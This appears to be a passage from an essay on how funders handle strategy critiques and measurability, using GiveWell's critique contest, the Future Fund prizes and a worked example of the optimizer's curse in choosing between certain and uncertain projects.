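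Funders also change strategy red-teaming to make it easier to measure. GiveWell limited its contest to critiques that staff could readily evaluate. Beckstead set high thresholds for the Future Fund's prizes partly because large changes in probability are easier to recognise. Both choices were sensible for a contest, but GiveWell's discouraged broad objections and Beckstead's discouraged small corrections.

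GiveWell's progress report shows a similar pattern in its follow-up to criticism. GiveWell gave itself 8 out of 10 for checking disease figures against several sources, but only 4 out of 10 for investigating factors that its models may miss. It has also trained an AI model that catches errors in its cost-effectiveness calculations with human oversight, but reports less success using AI to criticise its research. Errors in a calculation are easier to confirm than missing factors, so both people and software make faster progress on them.

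Suppose a model-testing project reliably does $3 of good per dollar, and a strategy project has a 10% chance each year of doing $50 of good per dollar and otherwise does none. The strategy project does $5 of good per dollar on average, but it has a 35% chance of doing no good in ten years. A funder who renews only projects with visible results will probably cancel it after the first year.

Noah Haber, one of the two first-prize winners in GiveWell's contest, showed why funders should still be careful with uncertain projects. If they always choose the project with the highest estimate, they will tend to pick ones whose estimates are too high by luck. Suppose similar projects do $1 of good per dollar on average, and the error in the strategy project's $5 estimate is as large as the real differences between such projects. The best guess is then halfway between $1 and $5, or $3, the same as for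 model testing. Projects therefore deserve some extra credit for being measurable, and a funder can estimate how much from the uncertainty in each figure.
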